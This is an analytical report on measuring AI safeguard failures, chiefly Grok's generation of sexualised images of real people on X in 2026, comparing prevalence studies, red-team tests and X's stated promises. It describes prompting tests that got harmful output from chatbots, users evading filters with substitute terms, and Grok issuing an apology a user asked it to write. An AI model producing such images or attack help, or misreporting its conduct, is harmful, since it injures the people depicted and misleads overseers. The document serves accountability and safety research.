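OpenAI said it had added safeguards after investigating the kind of request that Mindgard found. Mindgard then tested again and found other ways to get such images, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). OpenAI may have blocked the original wording, but the underlying weakness remained. Without counts from before and after, nobody can tell whether the safeguards made the images less common.

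After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a new approach to answering risky requests, CCDH compared it with its predecessor in ChatGPT. The prompts concerned self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, so most of the harmful output was not criminal. GPT-5 gave harmful content in 53 per cent of responses, against 43 per cent for its predecessor, and offered a follow-up in 99 per cent, against 9 per cent. With about a hundred prompts per model, the difference in harmful content could be due to chance, but the difference in follow-ups is too large for that. Offering to continue may be useful in ordinary conversation, but after a harmful answer it invites the user to ask for more.

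Retesting a model with only known prompts can make it look safer than it is. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 prompts released by an earlier study. By automatic scoring, 0.8 per cent succeeded on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. Newly written prompts still got through.

After the test of violent planning, Meta told CNN that it had introduced a "fix" but did not say what it was. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot. Only running the 18 scenarios again, with fresh variants, could show what these changes achieved.

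### The companies' objections

Companies often reply that testers do not behave like real users. In support of this argument, Meta told the Wall Street Journal that sexual content made up 0.02 per cent of the responses its AI features gave to users under 18 over 30 days. The figure may be correct, but it does not contradict the test. Suppose teenagers send 100,000 requests, 25 of which ask for sexual role-play, and the feature produces it in 20 of those cases. Sexual content then makes up 0.02 per cent of all responses, even though the feature failed in 80 per cent of the cases where it was asked for such content.

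The objection is stronger against claims about how much harm is occurring, which none of these tests can establish because the testers chose the requests. It also applies to some extent to the tests by GAO and by Kharlapenko and colleagues, whose methods required more persistence than most people have. It applies little to WIRED's bikini edits, which needed only plain requests.

Google and OpenAI responded to the CCDH and CNN findings by saying that they had since introduced newer models. The 2025 rates may therefore no longer be current, but the tested versions were public at the time, so the results still show what safeguards the companies considered good enough for release. The GPT-5 comparison also suggests that a newer model is not necessarily safer. In spring 2026, GAO obtained attack information from both companies' chatbots, though it used more forceful methods than CCDH had.

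OpenAI made a different complaint about Common Sense Media's tests of mental-health conversations. A spokesperson said in Education Week (2025) that the assessment did not reflect safeguards such as crisis hotlines, break reminders and notifications to parents. A test that scores only the chatbot's words can miss a warning to a parent. Testers should record such measures in a separate field, because a notification does not undo a harmful answer the teenager has already read. PBS reported that when a 2025 study found ChatGPT giving teenagers dangerous advice on drugs and suicide, OpenAI talked about better ways to detect distress but did not directly address the findings.

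The last objection is that the output was lawful or freely available. This is a valid objection to any headline that calls the hijab or bikini edits criminal. It also weakens some of the CCDH results, because anyone can find a school's campus map online, and counting a map as assistance means scoring it much like advice on choosing a weapon. A breakdown by type of information would be more useful than one overall rate.

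The objection is weaker when the user has already revealed a violent purpose. A shop assistant who sells kitchen knives should still refuse a customer who has just talked about stabbing someone. The objection is weakest against GAO's results, because the platforms combined a target, a method and other details into a plan, and GAO checked that the information was sufficient to carry out an attack. Even if each fact was public, the user no longer had to find the facts and work out how to combine them.

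## Measuring misuse in what users obtain

Researchers can learn how much harm a feature is doing through an observational study, in which they sample what ordinary users asked for and received, without sending any requests themselves. Such a study can estimate how much forbidden material the feature produces, whom the images show and how many users are responsible. Grok's public replies on X suit this method unusually well because the request and the resulting image are both public posts.

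### Two samples from the first weeks

AI Forensics published first, with *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). On 2 January 2026, Bouchaud collected two separate samples from posts made between 25 December and 1 January: 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had generated. Bouchaud filtered neither sample by content. A language model classified at least a quarter of the 50,000 posts as requests for an image. About 95 per cent were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. This pattern alone does not show misuse, because someone checking a stranger's claim would also mention Grok in a reply.

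Google's Gemini model then classified the 20,000 images. It found people in 94 per cent of them and "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, in 53 per cent. Of the people in minimal attire, 81 per cent presented as women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar shares. For a rate near 53 per cent, a sample of 100 gives a confidence interval roughly 20 percentage points wide, so the check could rule out large errors in Gemini's figures but not moderate ones.

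Gemini judged that 2 per cent of the images, about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people in any kind of clothing. Bouchaud looked through these images and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes, which is 0.15 per cent of the sample. Bouchaud's search would have missed any children whom Gemini had taken for adults. In most of the other examples Bouchaud describes, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok. Other users then asked Grok for degrading or sexual versions, which it supplied.

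The images also included Nazi symbols and Islamic State propaganda, whose distribution France and Germany restrict. Bouchaud did not extrapolate from the sample to all of X or offer a legal assessment.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) extrapolates from a random sample of 20,000 images to the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. It classed 12,995 images, or 65 per cent of the sample, as sexualised. To find children, the group used an AI-assisted process and then checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18. It counted 101 such images, or 0.5 per cent of the sample.

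Multiplying these shares by the total gives the published estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 that appear to depict children. The 95 per cent Wilson intervals are 2.97 to 3.03 million for the first estimate and about 19,000 to 28,000 for the second, so the published figures are stated more precisely than a sample can support.

Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more than chance. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95 per cent for the tool. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are truly sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. If both are 95 per cent, the false alarms and misses cancel out and the total is right. But the same score could come from perfect recall and precision of about 90 per cent, in which case the true total would be 2.7 million, or from perfect precision and recall of about 90 per cent, in which case it would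 be 3.3 million.

For children, the manual check removed false alarms but could not recover images that the AI-assisted process had missed. Requiring that a person be clearly under 18 also excluded teenagers whose age was uncertain. The count is therefore more likely too low than too high, at least for sexualised images in this broad sense.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the New York Times, provides a third estimate. The reporters used two AI models to classify 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. This is close to Bouchaud's results, which imply that 43 per cent of images showed women in minimal attire, although the two teams used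 different samples and classifiers. CCDH's 65 per cent is higher partly because it includes men and children.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a one-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. CCDH's estimate works out at about 11,400 an hour. The definitions differ, but all these studies found thousands of sexualised images an hour.

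### How "sexualised" became "child sexual abuse material"

CCDH's headline, method and table of results refer to the 23,000 as "sexualized images" that "appear to depict children", though later accounts often call them CSAM. Its method description uses "Child Sexual Abuse Material" for different material, which its researchers took steps to avoid viewing.

The wording shifted within days. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* quoted CCDH itself calling Grok an industrial-scale machine for producing "sexual abuse material". The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* then attributed to CCDH a finding that Grok had created child sexual abuse material every 41 seconds, which is 11 days divided by the 23,338 images. By December, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services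 Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which also turns a central estimate into a minimum.

A CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* kept to the wording "appear to depict children" but called the whole sample "manually reviewed". The published method describes manual review only for the images of children.

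The stronger label may be correct for some of the images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the example of a child's selfie, taken before school, that a user had Grok turn into a picture of her in a bikini. An English court could find such an image indecent, while American federal law might not cover it. A count based largely on revealing clothing cannot show how many of the 23,000 images would be criminal in either country. If the researchers' precautions kept the most explicit images out of the manual review, the count may also leave out the clearest cases of CSAM.

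"Non-consensual" was also added later. It appears in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. CCDH did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell whether the person had agreed, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the user had uploaded a picture. Its total of 3 million also counts bikini pictures of imaginary women.

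### The Delft study, step by step

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, used a much narrower category. They counted conversations in which a user explicitly asked Grok for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. This required the request as well as the image, and several rounds of sorting:

| Step | Conversations remaining |
|---|---|
| Public conversations with Grok, 19 February to 27 March 2026 | 2,039,067 |
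| Grok generated an image | 51,477 |
| The images could still be retrieved | 50,041 |
| An AI model flagged both an abusive request and compliance | 2,643 |
| A human annotator confirmed both | 1,526 |

At random times of day, ten accounts created for the study collected conversations from the page that lists Grok's replies. Each visit returned about 20 of the latest conversations, for a total of about 60,000 a day. This approximates a random sample, but it likely overrepresents quiet hours, because a visit returns about 20 conversations however busy Grok is. If abuse is more common at some hours than others, the estimate will be slightly off.

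An open AI model, Qwen3.5, read each request and compared the pictures before and after the edit. A single annotator then reviewed all 2,643 flagged conversations, so that fewer people had to see the images. The annotator confirmed 58 per cent of them and rejected the other 1,117. Without this review, the study would have reported a prevalence of 5.3 per cent instead of 3.05.

To measure agreement on such cases, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of them flagged. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two scorers, was 0.73 for whether the user had made an abusive request and 0.74 for whether Grok had complied. Both values conventionally count as substantial agreement, though well short of unanimity. The researchers disagreed about whether the person was real, whether the picture was intimate, and what had happened when an earlier image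 was missing. The estimated prevalence would have been 2.6 per cent with a stricter annotator who confirmed half of the flagged cases, and 3.4 per cent with a more lenient one who confirmed 65 per cent.

On the same 200 conversations, the model's recall, the share of true cases it caught, was about 98 per cent for both labels. Fontana and colleagues conclude that it probably missed few cases. Recall could be lower in the full data, because half the test sample was flagged, compared with only one conversation in 19 in the full data. In a sample of this size, 98 per cent recall means one miss on each label. If both misses were in the same unflagged conversation, that conversation would represent about 470 others in the full data, and the true prevalence would be about 4 per cent. One miss in 100 is too little evidence for a firm correction, but the model probably undercounted.

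Consent was harder to establish. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding these leaves 1,469 cases, or 2.94 per cent. The wording of a prompt is only a rough guide to consent, because users may lie about being the person pictured or may have permission from the person they refer to as "her".

### What users asked for, and of whom

The team used a language model to group the requests into 11 types. Most conversations contained more than one.

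| Type of edit | Share of confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Making clothing more revealing | 60.4% |
| Changing to a sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothing or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
| Swapping in a specific costume | 28.4% |
| Adding effects, props or other people | 25.5% |
| Changing the pose or camera angle | 20.2% |
| Changing the material or making it transparent | 14.7% |
| Enlarging parts of the body | 10.3% |
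| Altering the cut of a garment | 9.9% |
| Replacing clothes with swimwear | 5.2% |
| Altering the face | 5.1% |

More than half the cases involved no request to remove clothing or increase nudity. A filter or prompting test limited to such requests would miss these cases. Some users gave Grok two pictures, one of a person and one of a costume, and asked it to combine them. Neither picture has to be objectionable by itself, so the safeguard has to check them together with the request.

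About 86 per cent of the conversations had a single target, and 81 per cent of the people targeted presented as feminine. Elon Musk was among the most frequently identified men. The model classed 25 per cent of targets as content creators, 24 per cent as celebrities and 23 per cent as private individuals. These role figures are weak, because when two people checked a sample, the model had assigned the right role only 52 per cent of the time. The two checkers also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.44). Fontana and colleagues regard the private share as conservative, because some people in other categories may also be private individuals, but classification errors could also have inflated it. The gender figures are much more reliable, with an accuracy of 99.5 per cent.

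The mix of targets also depends on where researchers look. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined a 4chan board where users request AI-made sexual images and found that 55.8 per cent of the items showed people who were not celebrities.

### A small group of repeat users

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 per cent of users in the sample who had asked Grok for an image. Of these users, 669 had one case each. The other 170 accounted for 857 cases, or 56 per cent, and the nine most active accounted for 309, a fifth of the total.

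By a rough estimate, X could have prevented 45 per cent of the cases (687 of 1,526) by suspending each user after their first confirmed case. The other 839 were each a user's first case. The estimate optimistically assumes that X detects every case immediately and that nobody opens a new account. On the other hand, the sample includes only some of what each person did, so some users who appear once were probably repeat users too.

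Treating the conversations as independent gives an interval of 2.9 to 3.2 per cent around the prevalence of 3.05 per cent. But nine people contributed a fifth of the cases, and without those cases the prevalence would have been about 2.4 per cent. Another sample might include more or fewer such users, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Why 3.05 per cent is not a success rate

The Delft figure is a prevalence, the share of image-producing conversations that were abusive. It is not the chance that an abusive request succeeds. Let A be the number of abusive requests, s the share of them that succeed, and H the number of other conversations that produce an image. The prevalence is then

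sA / (sA + H)

In the Delft sample, sA is 1,526 and H is 48,515, but the data do not give s and A separately. If the 1,526 successes came from 1,600 abusive requests, Grok fulfilled 95 per cent of them. If they came from 15,260 requests, it fulfilled 10 per cent, and if they came from 152,600, it fulfilled 1 per cent. The prevalence is 3.05 per cent in all three cases, even though the safeguards would stop very few abusive requests in the first case and nearly all of them in the last.

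The number of refusals is missing. The team analysed only conversations in which Grok had generated an image, which excludes written refusals. Grok may also ignore a request, which leaves nothing on the page of its replies. Conger and colleagues reported in January that it was largely ignoring requests to dress women in bikinis.

Prevalence also falls as harmless use grows. If twice as many people asked Grok for cartoons and logos, H would double and the prevalence would fall to about 1.5 per cent, even though the number of victims would be the same. A company could get an even smaller figure by dividing by all conversations, including those without images. The same 1,526 cases are 0.07 per cent of the 2 million conversations.

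A prompting test on the same surface in the same weeks could supply the missing s. If 20 per cent of abusive requests succeeded in that test, the 1,526 cases would imply about 7,600 attempts. The calculation works only if the testers' requests resemble those of real users, and the table of edit types shows what those requests should contain.

The choice of category makes comparisons between the studies just as treacherous:

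| Study | Images from | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic sexualised people, including those in swimwear | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | 3.05% of conversations with an image |

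The table's 65 and 3 per cent figures count different things, so the gap between them does not show a fall. A holiday picture of a consenting adult in swimwear counts in the second row but not in the fourth. The Delft team has no data from before X restricted the feature in January, and says it cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. AI Forensics repeated its own measurement, and its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. This is better evidence of a change on X, though it too measures what Grok produced and not how often it refused.

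### What the samples leave out

All four studies in the table cover only public posts on X. AI Forensics found that people could get far more explicit images, including full nudity and sexual acts, from Grok's own website and app. Euronews (2026) reported that the group analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The rate in public replies could therefore fall while private use rose, and none of the four studies could detect that rise.

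Deletion removes evidence as well. Bouchaud collected posts up to eight days old, so the sample excluded anything that users or X had already taken down. The Delft study lost 1,436 conversations because their images had become inaccessible. The prevalence of abuse among all 51,477 image conversations would be 2.96 per cent if none of those was abusive and 5.8 per cent if all of them were. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because people delete posts for many reasons, but abusive images may well disappear more often than others. However, Engadget reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that images stayed available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

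None of the studies measured criminal output. The categories of minimal attire and sexualised imagery include much that is lawful everywhere. The Delft category is closer to the law on intimate images because it requires a real person and an explicit request. But the annotators decided for themselves what was intimate, and the confirmed cases include costumes and poses that English or American law may not cover. To turn 3.05 per cent into a rate of criminal output, someone would have to assess each image under one country's law.

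Researchers could answer more of these questions with better access to data. Fontana and colleagues applied to X in late 2025 under the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request publicly available data to study systemic risks. X declined. The team then used its own accounts and acknowledges that doing so probably broke the platform's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked AlgorithmWatch's research on AI-generated sexual images. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

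The company's logs should contain much of what outsiders lack, including refused requests, private use and deleted images. X and xAI could use them to publish, for each surface, how many abusive requests they detected and how many of those succeeded. Independent auditors would still need to check a sample of requests, because both numbers would omit any abusive request that the company's filters failed to recognise.

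## Comparing stated safeguards with observed behaviour: Grok on X

A later test can check whether a safeguard works as the company announced, but the test has to cover what the announcement covered. In January 2026, some reports compared a promise about one way of accessing Grok with a test of another, so both X and its critics could claim to be right.

### Turning a statement into a prediction

The tester starts with the company's exact words, because a paraphrase can lose their limits. In its announcement of 14 January, X promised to block edits of real people into bikinis only for "the Grok account", which replies to users in public threads. The Nightly's headline, *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations*, is fair but omits that limit. The tester also notes the date and the surfaces, account types and countries covered, then writes down what a user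 should no longer be able to do. A later test result can agree with that prediction, contradict it or fall outside it. A result outside it may reveal a serious weakness, but it does not show that the company broke its promise.

A confession or denial from Grok does not count as a statement from xAI, because a chatbot can produce either for anyone who asks. In late December 2025, Grok's account posted an apology for generating an image of two girls, aged about 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing, and said xAI was reviewing the matter to prevent a repeat. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that a user had asked Grok to write the apology, and that xAI itself had made no comment for days.

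### What xAI offered and what it forbade

xAI had openly offered adult content since the previous summer. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, had a "spicy mode" for this purpose, as Desmarais (2026) recounts for Euronews. AI Forensics dates the mode to August 2025 and reports that it allowed full nudity on Grok's website. Musk promoted Grok Imagine with posts that, according to Gizmodo, overwhelmingly featured sexualised AI-generated women. xAI's acceptable-use policy nevertheless banned pornographic depictions of real people, and its terms made users responsible for what they generated.

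Rules like these forbid users to do something but don't make the product refuse it, so they are not safeguards. X's first official response to the complaints, on 3 January, was similar. Its X Safety account warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", which can include permanent suspension. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* noted that X did not apologise for how Grok worked.

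Under the warning, persistent abusers should lose their accounts. The Delft study by Fontana and colleagues partly tests this. Its nine most active users accounted for about a fifth of the confirmed cases, an average of roughly 34 each in 37 days. Many of the images may have been lawful, and X may have suspended some of the nine after one busy day. But repeat users contributed a substantial share of the cases throughout the period, which would be surprising if X were suspending them promptly.

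### The paywall of 9 January

On 9 January, Grok's account announced that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", as Fortune (2026) reported. X confirmed the limit five days later and said it would help hold abusers accountable, according to Cyber Daily. If the restriction covered the whole product, users without a subscription should have been unable to generate or edit images.

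The restriction worked in public replies. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22 per cent of Grok's images on X before the change and almost all of them afterwards. If those users made no more images than before, the total fell by about 78 per cent, which probably prevented a great deal of abuse.

Futurism, citing WIRED, reported that Grok's web version still produced extremely graphic sexual images of real people for free. Horvath, writing for NBC News, found that the public reply account now seemed unable to make sexualised deepfakes, but Grok's app, its website and the Grok tab on X would still remove clothing from pictures of people who had not consented.

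Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, also doubted that payment details would identify abusers. He told Fortune that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. The nine most active users in the Delft study were presumably subscribers. If so, X should have had their payment details, but this did not stop them.

### What X promised on 14 January

On 14 January, X Safety for the first time announced limits on the kinds of image Grok would make. The statement combined several promises, each with its own scope:

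| What should no longer be possible | Surface | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" | Grok's public account | Everywhere, for all users |
| Creating or editing any image without a subscription | Grok's public account | Everywhere |
| Generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Grok's public account and the Grok tab on X | Only where such images are illegal |

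DW reported that the first restriction also applied to paying users. Gizmodo called the announcement "pretty confusing" because the rules depended on whether someone tagged the Grok account or opened the tab. None of the promises covered Grok's own app or website. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, noted that X had announced no changes to the chatbot or model features that let people make sexually explicit images.

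The region block is narrower than it appears. X did not name the places where it applied. Making a realistic bikini picture of an adult without consent is probably lawful in England, and US federal law does not forbid it, so the block, read literally, would restrict little in either country. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, welcomed the measures but objected that protection still came only after the abuse.

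X also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and "unwanted sexual content", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The same day, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", as The Nightly reported, and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He blamed failures on user requests and occasional "adversarial hacking" of prompts. He defended Grok's adult setting by saying it allowed only upper-body nudity, as in R-rated films, according to TechCentral.ie.

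The claim about upper-body nudity did not match the product. Most of the 2,000 Grok conversations that AI Forensics analysed that month contained nudity or sexual activity. Some may predate Musk's post, but the spicy mode had allowed full nudity since August. The hacking explanation does not fit the original wave of images either, because AI Forensics found that users needed only simple, direct requests.

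In his comment about children, Musk spoke only about what he himself knew. Five days later, AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine output showing people it suspected were minors, and reported it to French regulators and a French hotline. Suspecting that someone is a minor does not prove it, but a company that had received such reports could no longer claim to be unaware.

### The first checks

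On the evening of the announcement, reporters at The Verge used a free account in the Grok app to make revealing images of a person in a bikini. Their article, republished by TechYes, says this happened "despite the policy's claims". But X had made its promises about the Grok account and the tab on X, so the test exposed a gap in those promises rather than a breach of them. The Washington Times (2026) reported the next day that, according to multiple reports, people could still use the version of Grok on X to undress others. That would contradict X's promises more directly, at least for the public account.

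The best evidence that the measures worked comes from public replies. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. If the number of images also fell by 78 per cent, Grok was publishing roughly 96 per cent fewer such pictures. Some of the pictures no longer published would have been harmless, but a fall of that size must have spared many people.

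Most of this improvement came before the statement. The Telegraph reported on 13 January that Grok was censoring its responses to bikini requests, so X was probably announcing a change it had already made. A tester who used 14 January as the dividing line would have missed much of the effect.

### Reuters tests the chatbot

Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine reporters, six men and three women, in the United States and Britain. They gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They also told Grok invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented, and in some of these the person was shy or had survived abuse.

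| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% (70–90%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% (53–80%) |

The fall between the two rounds could easily be due to chance. The intervals are also too narrow, because all the requests came from nine people and some continued an earlier conversation. But the second round took place two weeks after the announcement, and even the low end of its interval is above 50 per cent, so a slow rollout is unlikely to explain the result.

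In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Across both rounds, 24 requests produced no sexualised image of the subject, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In other cases it gave no response, returned a generic error, or generated different and apparently invented people. Substituting an invented person may be a deliberate safeguard, but the generic errors may have been ordinary malfunctions.

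ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request, which shows that refusing was technically possible. The comparison makes them look slightly safer than they are, because the requests stated that the subject had not consented, which gave the models an obvious reason to refuse. Gemini and ChatGPT had both complied a month earlier when WIRED sent them plain requests for bikini edits.

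Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale, but the chatbot still made them on request. Most of what Reuters found therefore falls outside what X had promised. The region block may be an exception, but Reuters combined the American and British results, so its figures are of little help in checking it. A reporter in London received at least one bikini picture, but such a picture may be legal there, in which case the block would not have applied.

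The test does not disprove Musk's claim about illegal output either. Reuters requested no full nudity or explicit sex acts, and the English offence of creating an intimate image did not take effect until the following month. The results are much harder to reconcile with "zero tolerance" for unwanted sexual content, since the reporters had stated in writing that it was unwanted. However, X made that commitment for its own platform, and Reuters did not give separate figures for the Grok tab on X.

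X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, including whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

The title of Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggests another possible gap, between how well Grok protects women and how well it protects men. The article reported that X's adjustments stopped some of the more obvious requests but that creative wording still worked. If Grok did protect women better, a test with twice as many male as female volunteers could overstate the failure rate for women, who made up most of the real targets. Publishing the results by sex would show whether this happened.

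Common Sense Media checked a different safeguard, Grok's Kids Mode, and concluded that it did not work. It also found that Grok did not effectively identify teenagers, who could easily access the full adult experience. It criticised X for putting the feature behind a paywall, instead of removing it, in response to illegal material.

### Public replies in February and March

X's clearest promise was that Grok's public account would not edit real people into revealing clothing, for any user in any country. The Delft study tests this promise directly, although Fontana and colleagues did not design it to do so. They collected their whole sample after both sets of restrictions.

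The 1,526 confirmed cases include about 920 conversations in which the user asked for more revealing clothing and about 80 in which the user asked for swimwear, the example X had named. Even if half of these were mislabelled, hundreds would remain. The abuse continued throughout the period. On most days it made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations, but it exceeded 4 per cent on several days and peaked at slightly over 6 per cent.

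X had said it had taken measures "to prevent" such edits. Taken absolutely, that promise failed, though no filter stops everything. Because the study did not count refusals, it cannot show whether X had made the edits rare and difficult. Swimwear requests made up a small share of the successes, even though the feature had become notorious for bikini edits. This suggests that the block did catch the most familiar request but let other kinds through.

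Fontana and colleagues also summarise an audit by Lefkowitz (2026) of 43 incidents in which Grok produced images that sexualised a particular person. Lefkowitz identified substitute terms that users chose to evade the safeguards, and argued that the paid tier made money from the feature without addressing the risk. The audit can't measure how often attempts to evade the safeguards succeeded, because it covers only incidents in which Grok produced the images.

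### Old images and new ones

After an NBC report in April, X's safety team issued a broader statement, saying that X prohibited users from generating explicit non-consensual deepfakes and from using its tools "to undress real people". Like the warning of 3 January, this was a rule for users, but it no longer depended on the surface or on local law. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* compares the statement with what WIRED found two months later.

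In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported an analysis of public creations from Grok Imagine. Some showed full nudity or women performing sex acts, and some showed celebrities and at least one politician held against their will. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that dozens of deepfakes were still accessible on Grok's website that week.

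WIRED wrote that people were apparently still using Grok both to make and to host such material. These failures require separate evidence. An image online in June may have been made in January, before a repair, in which case its presence shows only that nobody removed it. To show that the generator still fails, a tester needs either an image reliably dated after the repair or a new request that succeeds. The public images prove the hosting failure but are, on their own, weaker evidence of what Grok would have generated in June.

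The hosting failure is serious in itself. A provider that improves its output filter can also run it on images it already stores, without waiting for a victim to complain. According to IBTimes UK, neither xAI nor X answered questions about the material, but the images and videos disappeared from Grok's website shortly afterwards, and X took down the links to them for breaking its rules. The companies were evidently able to remove the material once a journalist had pointed it out.

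### What X told the European Commission

X had also described its safeguards in the yearly risk reports that the Digital Services Act requires. In the report published in August 2025, X (2025) multiplied a score for each inherent risk by a score for the strength of its controls. Controls graded "managed" are stronger than those graded "defined".

| Risk on X | Before controls | Grade of controls | After controls |
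|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of CSAM | High | Managed | Low |
| Gender-based violence, including non-consensual nudity | High | Defined | Medium |
| Spread of terrorist content | Critical | Defined | High |

CSAM and gender-based violence start at the same level but end at different ones because X's controls for them differ. X gave itself a lower rating on gender-based violence because it had "no proactive enforcement" for non-consensual nudity and depended on reports. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Qiwei and colleagues, in which X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual sexual content within three weeks but quickly removed images reported for copyright. X has since connected its systems to StopNCII.org, which lets victims share digital fingerprints of their images with platforms.

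The better grade for CSAM is based on measures such as matching uploads against known abuse images, blocking search terms and scanning direct messages. These controls deal with what users post, search for or send, and do little about a tool on the platform that makes new images. X also rated the reach of CSAM as moderate because relatively few user reports concerned it, but user reports miss images made in private chats.

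According to Vergnolle, a legal scholar, none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok, although the law covers it as either part of X's service or a related system. The August report discusses generative AI as a source of content that "may then be disseminated on our Platform", even though the platform had included its own generative AI since December 2024.

X's report covers the year to June 2025, before the spicy mode and the photo editor existed, so X could not have described the events of the following January in it. But X also wrote that all its products went through safety checks before deployment, and that it assessed in advance any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Within days of the photo editor's launch, simple requests produced sexualised pictures of real people. Either the checks did not cover the most obvious misuse, or X knew the result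 and released the feature anyway. The European Commission is examining whether X prepared and submitted the required assessment of Grok before deployment.

X's August report suggests the misuse was foreseeable. In the section on gender-based violence, X wrote that several incidents that year, on and off the platform, had shown that generative AI could make such content more likely.

### Why the promises and the behaviour differed

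A repair limited to public replies explains most of what testers saw in January. Those replies improved sharply, while the app, the website and the tab on X still produced the images. Public replies were also where journalists, regulators and victims could most easily see the problem. But this explanation doesn't account for the Delft cases, which came from public replies.

The dispute was so confusing because X worded its safeguard narrowly. X announced a measure that sounded strict but left most of Grok unchanged. The promise covered only "the Grok account" and places "where it's illegal", so it was hard to break and protected few people outside public threads.

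Users adapted to the restrictions. Lefkowitz documented substitute terms, and Clubic reported that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. These workarounds probably explain part of the abuse that remained in public replies, but they are a poor explanation for the original wave, or for Reuters' results, since the reporters stated openly what they wanted. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that more than half of the requests it had collected used similar or repeated language that served only to nudify or degrade. The centre, a nonprofit that investigates online abuse, judged that platforms could easily detect and block such requests with little effect on other users.

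Staffing may explain why nobody fixed these weaknesses earlier. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens in similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The figure comes from two people who spoke to the newspaper, although Vergnolle attributes it to internal documents. A team that small could hardly test every surface before each release. But understaffing does not fully excuse the company, because management chose to hire so few people, and the company sharply reduced the public images within about two weeks once the pressure was high enough.

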